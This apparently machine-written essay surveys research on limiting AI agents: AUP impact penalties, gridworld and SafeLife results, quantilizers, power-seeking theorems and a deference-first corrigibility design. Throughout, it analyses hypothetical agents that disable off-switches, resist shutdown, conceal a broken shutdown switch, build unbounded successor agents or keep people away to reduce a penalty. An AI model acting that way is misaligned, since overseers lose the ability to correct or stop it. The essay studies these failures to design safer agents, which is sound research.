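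| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability failed Correction because it penalizes only losses of reachability, and Offset because it used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's two design choices. The table is therefore better evidence for those choices than for measuring impact on goals instead of states. The advantage of using goals is mainly practical, because relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, whereas AUP needs one learned function for each auxiliary goal, and five random goals were enough in Options.

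Model-free AUP learned by trial and error and compared each action with doing nothing for only one step, which is why it failed on Correction. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because Q is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from the next step, when it can still disable the switch. The penalty is the difference, 1. A rollout instead follows inaction until shutdown, which is worth 0, so the penalty is 250. Without rollouts, the agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and then it had no reason to reach the goal either.

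These are small, deterministic tests, and their designers already knew which mistakes to look for. The starting-state result may also depend on implementation details, since Krakovna and colleagues found that their agents with that baseline left the off-switch alone.

### A larger test in 2020

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, and the agent earns points for building gray patterns or removing red ones. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns, which do not affect its reward.

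Random rewards over such a large world would be too hard to learn. Turner and colleagues let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared AUP with a standard training method, PPO, that had no penalty.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
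| Build patterns, easy levels | Above PPO's | 27.8% |
| Remove red cells | About equal to PPO's | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Below PPO's | 63% |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

A cruder method, which penalized every cell that differed from its starting value, reduced side effects more than AUP did in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, it usually earned no reward. These results support measuring ability instead of change, but Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. They also used the one-step comparison that had failed in Correction, and none of the tasks involved an off-switch.

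It isn't clear why one auxiliary reward worked so well. On the easy levels, using four cut AUP's reward from 30.9 to 9.6 and raised its side-effect score from 2.19 to 3.77, and with eight it earned almost no reward. In the gridworlds, extra auxiliary goals had reduced side effects without hurting task performance.

### Setting λ

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that this might not be safe, because designers could lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction could skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. There may not even be a safe range, because news that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or the future of AI. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning about step size.

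In SafeLife, reward and side effects both fell gradually as the final λ rose. At final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, reward was 30.9, 12.1, 3.2 and 0, and side effects were 2.19, 0.99, 0.34 and 0. This is mildly reassuring, though an agent in a grid game has few dangerous plans it could suddenly switch to.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that even if designers could reliably limit an AI's impact, competition would push firms to loosen the limit, and some firm would loosen it too far. Turner still saw a use for AUP in robots that should not break things, but had become less hopeful about using it to contain very capable AI. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a dissertation that includes the AUP research, states that it offers no method that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power.

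### Undoing a wanted result

Arbital lists several ways an impact penalty could backfire. In one, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the death rate where it was. Taylor and colleagues describe the same kind of failure, in which an AI builds a house and then keeps its owner out.

AUP's stepwise baseline solves the simplest version of this problem. Once the house is built, the agent compares locking the door with leaving it alone, and locking it doesn't reduce the penalty. Rollouts bring part of the problem back, because the agent also predicts what will follow from finishing the house before it does so. If the owner's arrival would change what the agent could achieve, finishing the house incurs a larger penalty, and the agent may reduce that penalty by arranging in advance for the owner to stay away.

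The stepwise baseline also discourages repairs that people want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. A rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it means to close it. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Turner pointed out on AXRP that AUP makes this worse because it counts saving the vase as a gain in ability and penalizes the agent a second time.

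The 2020 paper returns to comparing with inaction from the start, and adds a reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. In two puzzles where an agent must collect coins without wedging boxes against walls, an approximate version averaged 0.53 and 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 2 and 3 without the extra reward. To stop the agent from undoing its task, designers would have to keep rewarding it for the finished result. Lindner and colleagues object that the continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and that many tasks have no clear finish. They would prefer a baseline that lets the agent undo its means, such as the open door, but not the consequences of its goal. A causal model could separate means from consequences when the task has a definite goal state. Turner expected any such distinction to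 be messy and open to exploitation.

All of this assumes that doing nothing is safe, but doing nothing while driving on a highway leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if a crash is always the default outcome, a driving agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Freezing the world

An AI penalized for differences between the actual world and one in which it never acted may try to force the two to match. In Arbital's examples, it edits its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or spreads across galaxies to keep matter where it would have been. AUP largely removes this incentive because doing nothing always has a penalty of 0, while taking control of a galaxy would have a large penalty for greatly changing what the agent could achieve. AUP passed the Interference test, which poses a small version of the problem.

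In Arbital's remaining case, an AI could set up a weather-control system early on so that its later actions disturb the weather less. AUP would penalize building the system, but the agent adds up its rewards over time, so a large penalty now could be worthwhile if it made many later penalties smaller.

### Chaotic systems

Small disturbances to the weather grow until almost every air molecule is somewhere other than it would have been. If the penalty counts displaced molecules, every action has the maximum impact, so the penalty doesn't discourage an AI from causing a hurricane where one would serve its goals. Arbital adds that the problem could stay hidden during training, while the AI's model of the world is still too simple to trace such effects.

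Armstrong and Levinstein would count only changes that the AI can predict. Suppose an AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who then swings a close election because of them. In their view this should count as low impact, since many other small things could have had the same effect. Lindner and colleagues recommend developing this approach, which compares probabilities rather than individual sequences of events. They also warn that the stepwise baseline doesn't solve the problem by itself. If λ is high, the agent does nothing, and if λ is low, the penalty doesn't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. An agent that predicts better notices more of these effects, so it has more reason to do nothing.

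AUP helps here by measuring changes in what an agent can do instead of every physical change. A shift in the wind rarely changes what a robot can accomplish, but a hurricane does. This depends on choosing auxiliary goals that concern relevant features of the world, and Turner recommends writing them in the same terms as the main reward. Even then, the penalty measures the size of a change and not whether it is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant where a penalty on the mass of waste may favor a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that reflect the difference, but they would then have to specify values, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

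### Backup agents

Suppose two AIs share a task, and each will take over the whole job if the other stops. Each reasons that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same work in its place. Each therefore measures its own impact as almost zero, although their combined impact may be large. An AI could also create this situation by building its own backup.

AUP does not solve this. If the agent is about to break a vase that its backup would break anyway, the two rollouts end in the same state and the penalty is close to zero. Armstrong, who first noticed the problem, and Levinstein proposed making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They called this a patch and cautioned that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

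## Whether the two limits work better together

Impact penalties and mild optimization fail in different ways, so Arbital recommends combining them and giving the agent a small goal that it can clearly achieve. A maximizer with an impact penalty works as hard to lower the penalty as to raise its task score. It will look for strange ways to reduce the twentieth decimal place of its impact, and such a search tends to find any flaw in the measure. A mild optimizer would get the impact fairly low and stop. But mildness alone doesn't rule out vast effects, because an easy plan can still fill the galaxies with pink cars. The recommendation follows a principle from computer security that designers should try to make each safeguard work alone, then assume it has a flaw they missed.

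Mildness probably protects an impact measure from being over-optimized, since the measure is a proxy just as the task score is. Whether a mild agent also needs an impact measure depends on the kind of mildness. An agent that only avoids effort might release a car-painting machine that copies itself if that were the easiest plan. A quantilizer based on human behavior would rarely do so, because people rarely do, so it has less to gain from an impact measure than Arbital's general argument implies.

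### What each limit needs

The two limits can also be seen as alternatives. A quantilizer needs a base distribution that its designers trust, but no measure of impact. Its guarantee covers every kind of hidden harm, including side effects, so designers with a safe enough base distribution have little use for an impact penalty. An impact penalty needs a measure and a baseline but no record of safe behavior, so it could limit an agent doing something that no person has ever done. If the measure were perfect, choosing at random among good actions, as a quantilizer does, would only reduce performance.

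Carey gives a reason to prefer quantilizing to maximizing a weighted sum of reward and closeness to human demonstrations, as many training methods do. An agent that picks the single action with the highest sum may pick the one that carries all the hidden harm. If demonstrators take that action one time in a million, it could do a million units of harm even though their actions average only one unit. With a continuum of actions, each has a probability of zero and the possible harm has no limit. The result doesn't apply directly to a language model trained with a KL penalty, because the model still samples its responses at random.

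An agent with an impact penalty also picks the single action with the best total, so it is just as exposed to harm that the measure misses. But measured impact should track the harm itself, whereas closeness to demonstrations measures only how familiar an action is. Suppose every action does at most κ units of harm per unit of measured impact, and doing nothing has no impact. With a penalty weight of λ, the agent accepts an action only if the gain in task utility, G, is at least λ times the impact, so the impact is at most G/λ and the harm at most κG/λ. Carey's worst case applies to this agent only if some harmful action has almost no measured impact, so that no such κ exists.

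### An example with a flawed measure

Suppose 1,000 actions are equally likely under the base distribution. The action with the highest proxy utility does 1,000 units of harm, but a flaw in the impact measure gives it a score of 0. Sixty others in the top 100 have a visible side effect that does 5 units of harm, and the rest are harmless.

| Agent | Expected cost if the measure misses the worst action | Expected cost if the measure registers it |
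|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximizer with a penalty | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 13 | 13 |
| 0.1-quantilizer that ranks by penalized utility | 10 | 0 |

When the impact measure misses the worst action, the penalty doesn't help the maximizer. The quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 actions, so its expected harm is (1,000 + 60 × 5)/100 = 13. Ranking by penalized utility replaces the 60 actions that have visible side effects with harmless ones, which lowers the expected harm to 1,000/100 = 10. Quantilizing provides most of the protection here because the visible side effects do little harm. If each did 500 units of harm instead of 5, the plain quantilizer's expected harm would be 310, and the penalty would still reduce it to 10.

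When the measure registers the worst action, a heavy enough penalty reduces the harm to 0 for both the penalized maximizer and the penalized quantilizer. Quantilizing then only lowers utility, because the maximizer takes the best harmless action while the quantilizer picks at random from the best 100.

Adding a penalty to a quantilizer's ranking preserves Taylor's guarantee, because the cap of 1/q holds however the agent ranks its actions. But quantilizing can weaken the penalty, because a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the whole top tenth of its ranking. If only 20 of the 1,000 actions had no side effects, 80 of the 100 it kept would have side effects. A maximizer with a heavy penalty would choose one of the 20. Designers could discard every action above an impact limit and quantilize over the rest, but this raises the cap. If the remaining actions make up a share s of the base distribution,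 the cap becomes 1/(qs). With 20 actions left, s is 0.02, and an action can become 500 times as likely as under the original distribution.

### Other ways to combine them

An agent that has to cure a disease can't have a low impact on everything. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper mentions "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the quantilizer must have low impact only within a domain that designers specify. For example, they might protect a factory's staff and power supply but let the system rearrange the machines. The hope is to get much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm. But designers have to know which parts of the world to protect, and impact measures were meant to make such lists unnecessary.

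Another suggestion, from an online discussion of quantilizers, is to build the base distribution from the penalty, so that actions with a lower AUP penalty get more probability. Designers would then need no model of human behavior. But nobody would know how much harm this distribution does on average, so a limit of 1/q times that harm would offer little reassurance. The distribution might also count variants of a plan separately, so a thousand versions of one dangerous plan that the penalty fails to detect would get a thousand shares of probability.

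Stuart Armstrong proposed making sure that a safe plan is easy. Suppose an AI's task is to make one paperclip, and its utility stops rising after the first. Its designers leave simple machinery for melting and stretching steel within reach of its arms. They can be fairly confident that a safe plan exists, because they can see how they would make a paperclip with it. If there is one such plan, there are probably many similar ones, so the top of the ranking should contain plenty of safe plans.

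Armstrong thought this would work best with an agent that picks at random among all plans scoring within a set percentage of the maximum. The designers know that maximum in advance because they capped the utility. Such an agent gains nothing by raising its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 if both plans qualify. Unlike a quantilizer, it has no fixed cap of 1/q on how much more likely a plan can become than under the base distribution. If the qualifying plans make up a share p of that distribution, each becomes 1/p times as likely. The factor is about 1.7 if 60% of the plans people would try are good enough, but a million if only one in a million is good enough. The machinery helps by making p large, so the proposal suits tasks that people already know how to do.

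### Shutdown and correction

Soares and colleagues set a standard for corrigibility that neither limit meets. They considered it a mistake to build a system that searches for ways to deceive its programmers or block its shutdown button, even if its designers are sure the search will fail. Quantilizers and impact penalties make an agent less likely to act on the incentive to do these things, but they don't remove the incentive.

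In a single choice, a quantilizer's probability of resisting shutdown is at most 1/q times the probability under its base distribution. If that distribution models human behavior, this bound should keep the risk of disabling the switch low, because people would rarely do that. Milder resistance is more common, however. If 5% of people would argue with a supervisor who told them to stop, a 0.1-quantilizer might argue half the time.

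The cap also limits how much more often the agent does something, but not how much less often. A corrigible agent should at least report a broken shutdown switch. Suppose 80% of people would report it and 20% would keep quiet, but reporting lowers proxy utility because the repair interrupts the work. Keeping quiet could then fill the top tenth of actions ranked by proxy utility, so a 0.1-quantilizer might never report the fault.

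AUP penalizes an agent for resisting shutdown. In the Correction gridworld, the penalty was enough to keep the agent from disabling its off-switch, though a larger reward could outweigh it. Shutdown there happened automatically unless the agent intervened. If operators instead ask an agent to shut itself down, AUP penalizes obedience, because shutting down would destroy the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, while doing nothing would preserve it.

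Turner's dissertation also describes avoiding side effects as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after a delay. Until then, the AI does best by maximizing its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. Such an agent would stay useful if corrected, but it would not necessarily accept the correction.

### Whether a quantilizer builds maximizers

According to Arbital, the key advantage of quantilizers is that, unlike satisficers, they are not indifferent between building a maximizer and staying mild. MIRI explains that if delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under the base distribution, a quantilizer will avoid it, even when the maximizer would achieve more utility. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) are less optimistic. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, they point out that a quantilizer has no special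 reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

A quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution. This cap also applies to building a maximizer, and the harm from building one includes whatever the maximizer later does. A quantilizer will therefore rarely build a maximizer if people rarely would. But its rule doesn't favor a mild successor over a more aggressive one, which may well score higher, so the protection comes entirely from the base distribution.

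This protection is weak in programming, where people routinely build optimizers. If one programmer in five would solve a scheduling problem with software that searches for the best schedule, a 0.1-quantilizer might always do so. Such software is usually harmless, but a base distribution drawn from the work of AI developers would also include training powerful new models. Successive agents could also become less mild. An agent with q = 0.1 might build one with q = 0.05, which might build one with q = 0.025, and after ten halvings q would be just under one in 10,000.

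Arbital's remedy is to count a successor's optimization as part of the optimization done by the agent that built it. A mild agent could then build an equally mild successor and still count as mild, but not a maximizer. This requires a general measure of optimization, which MIRI's 2016 agenda did not have.

### Whether quantilizers seek power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that seems to count against quantilizers. Their main example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and get a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer survives in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive. Likewise, Turner and Tadepalli expect capable agents to avoid deactivation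 and gain resources, because most goals are easier to achieve that way.

They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters, such as the utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their theorem covers maximizers, satisficers, quantilizers and even agents that minimize utility. It applies when a larger set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set, as the two survival outcomes contain two copies of the single death outcome. Of all the ways to reassign any utility function's values among the outcomes, those that make the agent favor the larger set outnumber those that make it favor the smaller set by at least n to 1.

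The proof for quantilizers assumes that the base distribution gives every available outcome the same probability. This is very different from making random movements, and Turner and Tadepalli compare a similar case to driving to a random destination instead of turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that imitates this base distribution would already reach outcomes that require power as often as any others.

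The tendency can disappear when the base distribution is drawn from human behavior. Suppose people accept shutdown 98% of the time and reach each of two other outcomes 1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer then avoids shutdown with probability at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, whatever utilities the three outcomes have. No reassignment of utilities makes it favor staying on, so the theorem's conclusion fails. A heavy AUP penalty can have a similar effect, since it lowers the score for gaining power whatever the main goal is. The theorem is a good reason to avoid uniform base distributions, but it doesn't show that quantilizers in general seek power. Its conclusion is also based on a count of utility functions, regardless of which ones designers are likely to choose.

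One critic has called quantilizers a dead end because an agent doesn't have to pursue its goal to the extreme to come into conflict with people. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips still has a reason to stop anyone from shutting it down. This is a fair objection to relying on modest goals, but a quantilizer's base distribution limits how often it acts on that reason.

### Putting deference first

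Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes an impact penalty part of a design that puts deference first. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. Waiting for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keeping the off-switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Having a low impact, by a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything.
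5. Doing the task, with a reward between −B and B.

Suppose the weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and B = 1. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, which lowers the weighted total by 20 points. The other four scores can change the total by at most 5 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 18 points, so they can never make up the difference. Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a one-round game always waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps the switch working.

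Low impact outweighs the task only if every irreversible act receives a minimum penalty. With these weights, the task reward can vary by 2 points and the impact score has a weight of 3, so the minimum is two-thirds of the largest possible penalty. The impact score gives no protection against an act that the measure misses, like the worst action in the earlier illustration. The agent also isn't a mild optimizer, because it still maximizes its total score, even though the bounded task reward can't make up for disobedience.

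Nayebi also proves that corrigible agents can do more harm than good. To rule this out, the design relies on an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its planned action looks worse than stopping. New agents are corrigible because they copy the five scores from the agent that creates them. If someone tampers with an agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, though Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

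The guarantee for many rounds allows for small errors in the learned scores and in planning, but its assumptions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the five weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight is multiplied by B. The margin for low impact is always less than the fourth weight. The first three weights are each larger than the fourth, so the sum is more than four times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which requires γ to be below 1/9. Such an agent would hardly plan ahead, since a reward one step away would count for less than a ninth of an immediate one. Larger gaps between the weights don't help, because the required margin grows with them.

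Nayebi's agent would no longer always defer if designers made it mild by quantilizing over its total score. If the base distribution waits for approval 5% of the time, those actions make up only half of the top tenth from which a 0.1-quantilizer samples, so the agent acts without approval the other half of the time. To prevent this, designers would have to remove the actions that don't wait before quantilizing. That would raise the cap on how much more likely an action can become than under the base distribution from 10 times to 200 times.
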